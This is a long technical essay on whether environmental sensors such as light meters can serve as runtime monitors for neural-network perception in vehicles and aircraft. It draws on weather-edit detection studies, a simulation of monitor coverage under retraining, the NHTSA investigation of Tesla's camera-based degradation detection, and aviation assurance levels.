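A limit on light makes sense only if darkness itself causes the errors. In ordinary driving data, night images can differ from daytime images in other ways that affect the error rate. Suppose that a detector misses 10% of nearby pedestrians and 40% of distant ones, whatever the light. If 30% of the pedestrians in the daytime images are distant, the detector misses 19% overall. If 70% of the pedestrians in the night images are distant, perhaps because more of those images come from fast roads, it misses 31%. The detector appears worse at night, although light has no effect on it.

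A monitor could use this correlation as long as it held. But it would reject good outputs on a route where most pedestrians at night are close by, and it would give no warning on a fast road by day. Conversely, if the night images mostly show people close to the camera under street lamps, they can hide a real effect of darkness.

The standard remedy is to change one factor at a time. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this by editing 7,481 daytime street images from the KITTI driving dataset. It added fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels, alone and in combinations of up to three. The vehicles in each scene stayed the same, so any change in detection came from the edits. The study tested three detectors at 4,201 settings.

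They scored each detector by F1, which counts both misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of vehicles found, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of vehicles missed. Li and colleagues required a score of at least 0.65. YOLO11s reached that score at 3,007 settings, Faster R-CNN at 2,266 and RT-DETR-L at 489.

The limits differed in shape as well as in size. YOLO11s had the best score on the unedited images, 0.78, but it was the only one of the three to fall below 0.65 with medium fog and the strongest darkening. When Li and colleagues used one detector's limits to judge another, they misjudged it at 34.5% of settings, compared with 0.95% when they used its own limits. Raising or lowering the other detector's limits by a fixed amount still left 5–12% of settings misjudged, because the detectors differed in how badly fog affected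 them relative to darkness. A designer therefore cannot take a limit from a published test of another network.

Each level of the edited fog has an extinction coefficient, which a forward-scatter meter could report. At the strongest level it is 0.06 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres for a dark object. The low-light scale is relative, so engineers would still have to find the matching lux values.

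The experiment also shows how much the scene matters when the weather is known exactly. Li and colleagues tried to predict whether a detector would meet the requirement on a single new image at a given weather setting. They were right 66% of the time when they used the average result from other images of the same drive. Adding information about what the image looked like in clear weather raised this to 78%, and testing the detector on the new scene at four settings raised it to 82%. A perfect weather sensor would provide only the information used for the 66% result. These results come from edited images, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the limits would hold in natural weather on a new route.

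### When conditions combine

Separate limits on light and rain can miss a dangerous combination of the two. In *PaniCar*, fading daylight alone did not destabilize the detectors, but when the parked car's emergency lights were flashing, the detectors' confidence varied over a wider range in the dark than in daylight. A minimum light level based on tests without flashing lights would have been too low for a road with a police car on it. Ordinary headlights could cause a similar problem, especially when a wet road reflects them towards the camera, but that would have to be tested separately.

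Distance is another factor that a light meter doesn't measure. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, varied fog, the height of the sun and obstructions in a driving simulator, and tested how well five detectors recognised a stop sign in the images. Low light from fog or a low sun reduced recognition the most. Combinations of bad weather and obstructions also made recognition worse, as did greater distance from the sign.

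Rain can also move the point at which the car needs to detect the sign. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres as

*sr* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250*f*)

where *s* is the speed in kilometres per hour, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. At 48 km/h with a one-second reaction, a car needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). On the wet road the detector must recognise the sign at twice the distance, where the sign looks half as wide. A light limit that is safe in dry weather may therefore be too low in rain, even if the rain doesn't affect the picture at all.

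Testing every combination of three factors at nine levels takes 729 tests for each detector. Li and colleagues instead fitted a smooth surface to the results so far and chose each new test to settle the most doubtful verdicts. This took 69 tests on average. In 188 of 190 runs, the method wrongly passed at most 5% of the failing settings and wrongly failed at most 5% of the acceptable ones. In the other two runs, the detector failed at only six settings in one and 13 in the other, and the method missed one failure in each. Small pockets of failure are therefore the easiest to miss, and an unusual combination such as flashing lights in the dark may well be one.

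### Deriving the conditions from data or from hazards

Designers also have to decide which conditions to test. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from the hazard, which for a self-parking car is failing to detect a pedestrian. They work backwards through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could lead to the hazard, until they reach measurable conditions such as illumination in lux and visibility in metres. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, which combines the probabilities of linked events. When a sensor reports rain, for example, the Bayesian network updates its estimate of the pedestrian detector's reliability.

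This method makes engineers state why a condition should matter before they look for a correlation. Its weakness is that experts supply the first set of probabilities. It also multiplies the probabilities of two events that must occur together, which is correct only if the events are independent. For example, if fog is present 2% of the time and darkness 30%, the product is 0.6%, but if half of all fog occurs in the dark, the true figure is 1%.

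Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits by training a decision tree on simulated drives, and one of the resulting rules shows why causal reasoning is still needed after the data are collected. At higher speed in heavy rain, with the sun above a certain angle, the rule places the car inside the ODD when its fog value is at most 2,615 and outside when the value is greater. Their list of conditions measures fog by visibility in metres. If the rule's fog value is also visibility in metres, the rule would let the car drive in fog and stop it when the air cleared. The tree probably fitted a coincidence in the simulated drives, and an engineer who knew the expected direction of the effect could have rejected the rule.

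Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the whole ODD from recorded operation. Each recorded state becomes the centre of a small bell-shaped region, and a new state gets a score between 0 and 1 from each region according to how close it is. The method combines the scores as

*α* = 1 − (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)…

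For example, if two nearby recorded states give scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 0.8. The new state counts as inside the ODD if *α* is above a threshold. Developers can set this threshold so that it excludes no more than, say, 10% of held-out states known to be inside.

They tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. More than 99% of the states it accepted were inside the known ODD, but it accepted only 59% and 46% of the test states that were inside, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. As Christensen and colleagues point out, the result shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If a car's recordings include many hours at dusk, the method will place dusk inside the ODD even if the detector misses half the pedestrians in that light.

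Herd and colleagues keep a separate estimate of the detector's performance for each combination of conditions. They start each estimate with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a few real cases cannot produce an extreme result. The detector found 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, which gives (5 + 1) / (22 + 2), or 0.25. Their test set contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The estimate for that condition is 0.33 rather than zero, and the method marks it as highly uncertain. Engineers can then see whether a condition needs a better detector or more data.

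This makes the estimates sensitive to errors in identifying conditions. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into rarer conditions and found that the rare conditions soon looked too safe. By the same calculation, moving just 1% of the clear-day results, or about 42 people, into the foggy group would raise its estimate from 0.25 to 0.51. A calibrated sensor that recorded conditions during data collection would reduce such errors, even if the finished vehicle didn't carry one.

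*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a check that counts the distinctive points a robot's camera can track. The count drops both in visually poor conditions and when the camera faces a blank wall. A light reading taken at the same moment would help tell the two apart.

### Why retraining can make a limit obsolete

A light limit is specific to one version of a network. For example, further training on night images lowered the night-time miss rate of one of George and colleagues' detectors to its daytime level. A limit based on the earlier version would still switch the detector off every evening, although darkness no longer predicted its errors.

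Retraining can also reduce the share of errors that a monitor catches. Suppose a network makes 100 dangerous misses in a given period, 60 in the dark and 40 in daylight, and a monitor with a light meter rejects every output in the dark. The monitor catches 60% of the misses. Retraining then cuts the misses in the dark to 10 but raises those in daylight to 45, for a total of 55. The monitor now catches only 18% of the misses, and the system as a whole is less safe, because 45 misses get past the monitor instead of 40.

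Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed this effect in simulation. A neural network drove a car, and a conventional monitor with its own lidar braked when it detected an imminent collision. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios with the same monitor. They measured the monitor's coverage, the share of the network's crashes that it prevented.

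| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

*Two versions of the same driving network with an unchanged monitor.*

The fifth version was safer than the second on its own, but the monitored car crashed more often with the fifth version at all four traffic levels tested. The extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. Engineers who assumed that the monitor's coverage stayed the same would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39%.

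The simulated car was far less safe than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result to show that the effect can occur, not to estimate how common it is. Their monitor measured obstacles, not light, but their reasoning applies to any monitor that catches only some kinds of error. They conclude that engineers must reassess the network and monitor together after every change. Vardal and colleagues likewise include rebuilding the monitors in their process for updating a network. An environmental channel is easier to update than a learned monitor because the sensor stays the same and only its limit has to change, though finding the new limit still requires new tests.

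### An experiment that would settle the point

Engineers could determine whether measured conditions predict failures for a particular vehicle in two stages, keeping the network, camera and exposure settings fixed throughout. The first stage would identify which conditions cause the network to miss objects. On a closed track with adjustable lamps, the team would place dummies at several distances and lower the light in steps, with the road dry and then wet, and with oncoming headlights off and then on. Because the rest of the scene would stay the same, any change in the miss rate would come from the factor the team had changed. Calibrated meters on the vehicle and beside the dummies would show how closely the vehicle's own light reading matched the light at the dummies.

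To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than 1% of pedestrians, the team would need 299 independent encounters without a miss. Four light levels, two road surfaces, two headlight settings and two distances make 32 combinations, which would require about 9,600 encounters if each were tested to that standard. Choosing the settings as Li and colleagues did could reduce this number, at the risk of overlooking a small set of conditions in which the detector fails.

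The second stage would test whether the light reading predicts when the detector fails on the intended routes. The vehicle would record light sensor readings and camera images together by day, at dusk and at night. People would then label every pedestrian, with help from lidar, including those the detector missed in good light. The team would set the light limit on one group of routes and test it on another. They would compare the limit with random rejection of the same share of outputs, a rule based only on the time of day, and statistics from the camera image.

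The light sensor would pass if the network's miss rate above the light limit met the safety requirement on the new routes, and if the sensor caught clearly more misses than the random and time-of-day rules for the same number of rejections. If most of the dangerous misses happened above the limit, the vehicle would need another kind of monitor, however accurate the sensor was. If the miss rate was about the same above and below the limit, the sensor would add nothing for that version of the network, and the team would have to repeat the comparison after the next retraining.

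## Whether the monitor needs its own sensor

If tests on a particular vehicle show that low light is a good predictor of failure, the monitor needs a light reading, which the camera itself can provide. Automatic exposure compensates for dusk in the picture, but the monitor can estimate the light level from the exposure settings. Suppose a camera with a fixed aperture needs half a millisecond at normal gain in 100,000 lux. If it later needs 33 milliseconds and 16 times the gain to make an equally bright picture, the light has fallen by a factor of about 1,000, to roughly 95 lux. Snow or dark asphalt will distort the estimate because the camera measures reflected light, but software could correct for some of that error.

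The main reason to add a sensor is that whatever blinds the camera may also corrupt any measurement taken from its images, while a separate instrument keeps working. The benefit depends on how often the monitor and the network fail at the same time.

### Failing together

Two components fail independently if the failure of one leaves the other's chance of failing unchanged. Let *N* mean that the network makes an error, and *M* that the monitor would let an error through. The chance of an undetected error is

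P(*N* and *M*) = P(*N*) × P(*M* | *N*)

where P(*M* | *N*) is the chance that the monitor fails given that the network has failed. This equals the monitor's overall failure rate, P(*M*), only if the two are independent.

The difference can be large. Suppose that 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in thick fog, and that a network and an image-based monitor each fail in 0.1% of encounters in clear air and 50% of those in fog. Each then fails in about 0.6% of all encounters. Multiplying the two rates gives 36 undetected errors per million encounters, but the true figure is about 2,500, because most failures of both the network and the monitor happen in fog. When the network fails, the monitor also fails 42% of the time.

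Replacing that monitor with one whose sensor fails just as often overall, but equally often in fog and clear air, reduces the undetected errors to 36 per million. This is about 70 times fewer than before, because the monitor's failures no longer tend to coincide with the network's.

### What can defeat both at once

A separate sensor gives this benefit only if it shares no other point of failure with the camera, such as a window. On a shared window, a thin film of road salt is more dangerous than thick mud, which at least makes a light sensor read dark. The salt scatters low sunlight across the picture and washes it out, but it lets most of the light through, so the sensor reads almost normally. Separate windows protect against a local smear but not against spray that coats the whole front of the vehicle.

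A shared power supply also links the monitor to the network. A complete loss of power need not be dangerous, because designers can make the switch connect the backup whenever the monitor's signal disappears. A partial drop can be dangerous if the circuit that compares the light reading with the limit takes its reference voltage from the shared supply. A 20% drop in voltage then lowers a 99-lux limit to 79 lux, and with a sensor that reads 10% high, the monitor trips at a true 72 lux. In the earlier example, where the light falls by 20 lux a second and the handover takes two seconds, the network stays in use down to 32 lux, well below the 50 lux it needs. Giving the monitor its own regulated reference voltage would prevent this.

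If the monitor's software runs on the same computer as the network, one crash can stop both. A last reading of 400 lux may then stay in memory while the car drives into the dark. The monitor can reject stale readings by checking when each was taken, if it uses its own clock.

Adding separate sensors does not protect against a wrong assumption about the environment. If nobody has discovered that the network needs more light on wet roads, the monitor will apply the same mistaken limit to a second and third light sensor as to the first. The only remedy is to test the limit in conditions chosen by people who did not rely on the network's training data.

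### Where the sensor sits

A working sensor can still give the monitor a misleading reading because of where it is mounted. For example, a lorry with a light sensor on its roof, four metres above the ground, might pass under a street lamp eight metres high. The sensor is half as far from the lamp as the road is, so it receives about four times as much light. If the road has 30 lux, the sensor reads 120, and a monitor with a 99-lux minimum accepts the network even though the road is too dim for it.

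On an unlit road, the same sensor can cause the opposite error. Main-beam headlights with an intensity of 90,000 candelas put 100 lux on a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, but a sensor facing the sky registers almost none of that light. The monitor would reject the network even though the pedestrian is well lit. This error is usually safe, but it would disable the network on every country road at night.

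The direction a light sensor faces matters most when the sun is low. When the sun is five degrees above the horizon, a flat sensor facing the sky receives only about 9% of the direct beam because the light strikes it at a shallow angle, while a camera facing the sun receives nearly all of it. An upward-facing sensor can therefore give an unremarkable reading when glare is at its worst.

The designer could point the sensor the same way as the camera and narrow its field of view to match, but the closer the match, the more problems the two share. A sensor beside the camera, behind the same glass, gives the most relevant reading but is affected by the same dirt and glare. Moving it to the other end of the vehicle reduces the shared dirt but makes the reading less relevant. As a compromise, the designer could fit a sensor in each place and use the lower reading for the darkness limit, though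 this would cause more unnecessary handovers.

### The investigation of Tesla's camera monitoring

The closest thing to a large-scale test of monitoring through the main cameras is a US investigation of Tesla, whose "Full Self-Driving" system (FSD) drives the car under a human driver's supervision. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also developed "degradation detection" software, which is supposed to warn the driver when visibility becomes too poor. This software is the runtime monitor, and the driver is the backup. As far as the public documents show, the monitor depends on the same cameras as the driving software.

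The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

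On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes this as a step the agency must take before it can seek a recall. The number of crashes had risen to nine, with one death and one injury, and NHTSA was looking into six more incidents that might be related.

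The agency had also changed its description of the problem. In 2024, it described a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. By 2026, it alleged more specifically that the monitor failed to detect that the system was degraded and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new stage, reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

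An alert immediately before a crash is of little use to a driver who is not already braking. At 100 km/h a car covers 28 metres every second. By the stopping-distance formula given earlier, a car whose driver takes 2.5 seconds to react needs about 123 metres to stop on dry asphalt, so the alert would have to come at least 4.4 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at that speed. NHTSA later wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

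### Tesla's position

Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla has repeatedly said the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. That reasonably describes the driver's responsibility, but a driver who relies on the car to report failing cameras still needs the report in time to intervene.

Tesla also began developing an update to the degradation detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the November 2023 fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it had concerns about both the original and updated versions.

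Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. The claim appears in the document that closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). If the term means that the network takes the sensor's raw values as input, the change could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. It could not recover detail lost when pixels saturate or when fog or dust scatters light before it reaches the lens.

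### The information request of July 2026

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert the system disengages. These intervals and the driver's reaction time make up the response time *T* in the formula for setting a limit. NHTSA also asks which kinds of poor visibility the software cannot recognise.

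NHTSA also asks about two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It requests the size of their training sets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the decision thresholds, and the counts of correct and false detections. The questions about training data suggest that both versions are learned, like many of the image-based monitors described earlier. NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the software to miss more real cases.

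Part of the problem may be the warning rather than the detection. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks for the studies behind that decision. It also asks whether public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, are accurate, including Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions". If that were true, the ODD would have no visibility limit for a monitor to enforce.

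One request that drew particular press attention concerned "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had given NHTSA. The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that the document "almost certainly" shows radar catching situations that cameras miss. But the contents are not public, and a title is weak evidence of what engineers found.

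Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the radar document, photon-counting and the details of each crash. No recall, closing decision or public version of the answers appears to have followed by early December 2026.

Much of the evidence may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked information about eight reported incidents, arguing that it would show competitors how the software works. An earlier answer from Tesla has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

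### Whether another sensor would have warned in time

The investigation provides real examples of a camera-based driving system and its monitor failing together, but it does not provide P(*M* | *N*), because NHTSA selected the cases by their outcome. The same nine crashes could have occurred if the software had warned drivers in time on 990 of 1,000 occasions when the cameras were blinded, or on only 11 of 20. Tesla's counts of correct and missed detections would help to distinguish these possibilities, although NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to under-report crashes.

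The warnings may have come late even though the pictures showed the glare or dust clearly. The software may have had too lenient a threshold, or too few examples of such conditions in its training data. Tesla estimated that new software might have made a difference in three crashes, which suggests that some of the pictures did contain usable evidence. The company made no such claim for the other six, but their pictures may have contained some too.

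A light meter with a minimum limit would probably not have helped in these crashes, which involved glare, fog and dust. All three can leave a daytime light reading well above the limit. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers conditions that the vehicle cannot clear itself, and the agency notes that headlights may deal with darkness and wipers with rain.

A forward-scatter meter might have detected the fog, and perhaps the dust, but only once the car was inside it. Suppose a car enters a dust cloud at 100 km/h, the meter takes one second to respond and the driver takes another 2.5. The car will travel 97 metres before the driver brakes and another 53 while stopping, so the warning would come too late to avoid hitting a vehicle standing 100 metres inside the cloud. If fog thickened gradually over several kilometres, the same meter could warn the driver long before visibility became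 poor. NHTSA did not state in its published summaries how quickly visibility fell in the nine crashes.

For glare, calculating the sun's position could give much earlier warning, but it would also cause false alarms. At the equinox, at a latitude of 40 degrees, the sun is less than ten degrees above the horizon for about 52 minutes after sunrise and another 52 before sunset. A rule that rejected the cameras whenever the car faced a sun that low would affect many commuters on every clear day, including those whose cameras were still working adequately. A forward-facing light sensor could confirm that the sun was not behind cloud or a building, but the designer would still have to determine how much glare the network can tolerate.

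These are estimates from the physics. Nobody appears to have tested whether a separate light or visibility sensor would have warned the drivers in the Tesla crashes in time, and the published evidence lacks the measurements needed for such a test.

### Radar would do a different job

Public discussion of the case has centred on radar, which is not an environmental channel. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects from the echoes of radio waves it sends out. Fog and dust weaken radio waves far less than they weaken visible light, so radar might have found a vehicle that the cameras had missed. A visibility sensor could only have shown that the cameras were likely to miss it. But a radar reading of an empty road does not show whether the cameras have a clear view.

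Radar can still help with monitoring, since repeatedly finding vehicles that the cameras miss is a good reason to distrust the cameras. But this comparison needs an object in range and software to match echoes with camera detections, so it is closer to an integrated monitor than to a photodiode with a fixed limit.

Musk objects that radar makes perception worse. In messages that Electrek published, he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer. He conceded that high-resolution radar combined with vision would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that it has existed for years. Cost is also part of the argument. In Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Musk defends a "pure AI solution with cameras" and estimates that a Tesla costs a quarter or a fifth as much as a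 car from Waymo, a robotaxi company that uses a larger set of sensors.

The claim about noise cannot be right in general. When a Kalman filter combines a prediction of variance *P* with a reading of variance *R*, the result has variance *PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is always smaller than *P*. In the earlier example, adding a radar with a typical error of 0.4 metres to a prediction with a typical error of 0.3 reduces the error to 0.24. But the formula assumes that the filter uses the correct variance for the radar's errors and that these errors are unrelated to those in the prediction. If the software mistakes an echo from a bridge for a stopped lorry, the assumption fails and the car may brake unnecessarily. Musk's objection is plausible if the radar makes many such errors and the software combines the data poorly.

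This objection is weak against an environmental sensor, because the car doesn't use the sensor's readings to perceive the road. A faulty light sensor can trigger an unnecessary handover or fail to trigger a necessary one, but it cannot make the car detect a lorry that isn't there.

### A separate sensor that still failed with the network

Even a monitor with different sensors and conventional software can fail when the network does. The clearest example is the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, described earlier, in which the monitor had its own lidar and used no machine learning.

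A monitor's coverage depends on which hazards the network creates, so (1 − coverage), which is P(*M* | *N*), is a property of the network and monitor together. The study was designed to test a shortcut that treats coverage as a property of the monitor alone. Engineers would estimate the network's hazard rate and the monitor's coverage separately, then multiply the hazard rate by (1 − coverage) to get the accident rate. This would take much less testing than measuring the accident rate directly, and it would seem to let them change the network without reassessing the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues call the shortcut "illusory" because coverage depends on the network.

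The researchers set up the test in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random variations of each. The network first drove every trip alone until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the drive with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. They counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. Without the replay, an early, unnecessary stop could have changed the drive so that the original hazard never occurred, making the monitor seem better than it was.

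The table divides the crashes in normal traffic into those that the monitor prevented and those that it did not.

| Version of the network | Crashes per km, network alone | Prevented by the monitor | Not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Third | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Fifth | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

*Crashes per kilometre in normal traffic. The third column is calculated from the others.*

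Between the first and second versions, both kinds of crash fell by nearly half, and coverage stayed at 76%. The shortcut relies on this always happening. Between the second and fifth versions, preventable crashes fell by more than half, but the others did not fall.

Separate hardware could not prevent this, because some situations are hard for both components. For example, a child who runs out from behind a parked van leaves little time for either a camera or a lidar to detect them. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Terrosi and colleagues did not report the situations in which their monitor failed. They also did not test a monitor that shared the network's sensors, so the study cannot show how much the separate lidar improved coverage.

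The setup also favoured the monitor, because the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. It raised false alarms in between 0.4% and 1% of the simulation steps. The simulator ran ten steps a second, so a rate of 0.5% means one false alarm every 20 seconds on average. If each had triggered emergency braking in real traffic, some would probably have led to rear-end collisions.

To estimate P(*M* | *N*) for an environmental channel, engineers therefore have to observe it during the network's actual failures. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 10% of them, they would need 29 independent failures, all caught by the monitor. If the network fails once in 10,000 encounters, collecting that many would take about 290,000 encounters. They could collect failures much faster in a fog chamber or on a dark track, but the result would apply to the road only if the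 network fails on the road for the same reasons and in similar proportions.

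## What it takes to assure the monitor

Chamber tests can show when a light sensor trips, but they cannot show that the network is unsafe below the chosen limit and acceptable above it. That depends on how the network behaves in scenes nobody has photographed yet. Aviation rules specify how much evidence each part of a system needs, and they let engineers put most of the effort into the monitor if certain conditions are met. A light sensor alone probably cannot meet those conditions.

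### Splitting the assurance levels

Civil aviation uses development assurance levels (DALs) to set how rigorously engineers must develop each function to avoid design errors. On large aeroplanes, level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, level C where it would have a major effect (such as significantly increasing the crew's workload), and level E where it would not affect safety. Separate targets limit how often a function may fail per hour.

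Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, tests at level C must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a monitor rejects the network if the reading is below 99 lux or the sensor reports a fault. That decision needs three tests, one with neither condition true, one with only the low reading, and one with only the fault. Level A requires much more, including independent reviews, but a light monitor contains so few decisions that the work is manageable.

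The same kind of test is almost worthless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single image can therefore achieve 100% coverage and reveal next to nothing about how the network will handle other images.

Splitting the levels seems to offer a way round this problem. If a function as a whole needs level A, current practice with conventional software lets engineers develop the monitor and backup to level A and the complex function only to level C. An error in the complex function then causes harm only if the monitor also lets it through. Fenn and colleagues examine whether engineers can do the same when the complex function is a neural network, and find that current aviation processes impose three conditions:

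1. Engineers must develop the network to at least level C, and can claim the reduction from level A only once in the whole design.
2. The monitor must correctly detect all the network's failure conditions, under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

They think designers could keep the network from disabling the monitor by isolating the two. For a light sensor, this means separate wiring, processing and power. They are unsure whether the other two conditions can be met for machine learning.

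Engineers have no agreed way to demonstrate rigour or establish failure rates for a learned component. Fenn and colleagues mention a 2020 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean that claims to determine such rates in a safety-critical aviation application. The published version leaves out the substantive explanation of the method, so outsiders cannot check it.

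Designers can claim the reduction only once, so that they don't count the same kind of protection twice. If they fit a second, independent landing system and use it to justify lowering the camera-based system from level A to level C, they cannot then cite the light monitor to lower the network further, to level D.

The hardest requirement for a light sensor to meet is detecting every failure condition. In aviation, a failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as guidance that steers it beside the runway, and darkness is only one possible cause. Even a sensor that detects darkness every time will miss the same failure condition when glare causes it or when the network misreads an ordinary daytime scene. Designers would need other monitors for those causes, or a check on the guidance itself, such as a comparison with satellite positioning.

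Fenn and colleagues reach a stricter conclusion about a similar design, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Neural networks produce its advice over most of the range of inputs, and a conventional lookup table takes over where the networks are known to perform poorly. Because only one of the two handles each input, they treat the design as equivalent to a single channel and allow no reduction in assurance for the networks. They do not apply this reasoning to the environmental channel. But a system whose light sensor hands control to a backup in the dark still relies on the network alone in daylight, so the network seems to need no less assurance there than it would without the sensor.

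### The safety argument, claim by claim

Bloomfield and colleagues provide templates for safety arguments, which consist of claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. The templates also include "defeaters", which are reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a light sensor reading 30% higher than a reference meter. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, the laboratory may have calibrated the sensor under a lamp whose colour differs from daylight.

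For an environmental channel, the main claim might be that whenever outside conditions make the network unacceptably error-prone, the system stops relying on it in time and does something safe. Engineers would support this with five narrower claims: the list of harmful conditions is complete, each limit is justified, the sensor is accurate, the system switches to the backup in time, and the backup is safe. The templates also call for a "side claim" explaining why the narrower claims are enough to support the main one. The five claims would not be enough to show that the system as a whole is safe, because none covers the network's errors in good conditions.

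**The list of conditions is complete.** Evidence for this claim would come from hazard analysis, records of the network's failures, and trials run by people who did not build it. Christensen and colleagues distinguish the parameters in an operational design domain (ODD) and their ranges from how those parameters interact. The ranges can be fairly evident, but the interactions are often almost impossible to define in advance, especially where they depend on the weather. A list can therefore include darkness and rain but omit headlights reflected in a wet road.

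The ODD also describes only what the designers had in mind. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real-world conditions that a system may encounter. If a harmful real-world condition is missing from the design documents, the monitor will not cover it either.

Nobody can prove such a list complete, but engineers can estimate how much it leaves out. If they collect 59 independent failures without regard to the list, and all 59 occur in listed conditions, they can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of failures happen in unlisted conditions. This estimate can easily be wrong, because almost any scene will match some entry on a long enough list, and someone who knows the network failed will look harder for a match. The people who classify the scenes should therefore see failures and successes mixed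 together, without knowing which is which.

**Each limit must be justified.** The limit normally comes from the network's own development, which Fenn and colleagues warn may be less rigorous than the monitor requires. If the network is a level C component, its test images, labels and analysis tools may all come from level C work, but the limit derived from them is used in a level A monitor.

Testing the monitor may not reveal a wrong threshold. If the network's developers misplace a decimal point and specify 9.9 lux instead of 99, the monitor's code can still pass every test against its specification. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the step where this goes wrong. Engineers replace a claim that a component has some property, such as detecting unsuitable light, with a claim that it meets a set of requirements, such as tripping below 99 lux. They then have to show that the requirements are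 well defined, complete and valid. Without good data about the network, they cannot show that the lux figure is valid.

The limit may also lose its meaning as it is translated from one layer of the design to the next. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes how engineers allocate and refine an operational design domain (ODD) through successive layers of a system, so that each layer has its own. "Daylight" for the aircraft might become 99 lux for the monitor and a range of pixel values for the network. Dario and colleagues caution that system-level boundaries do not always match the boundaries that matter in the network's data. An aircraft can be within its permitted daylight hours when the image is already unlike anything in the training set.

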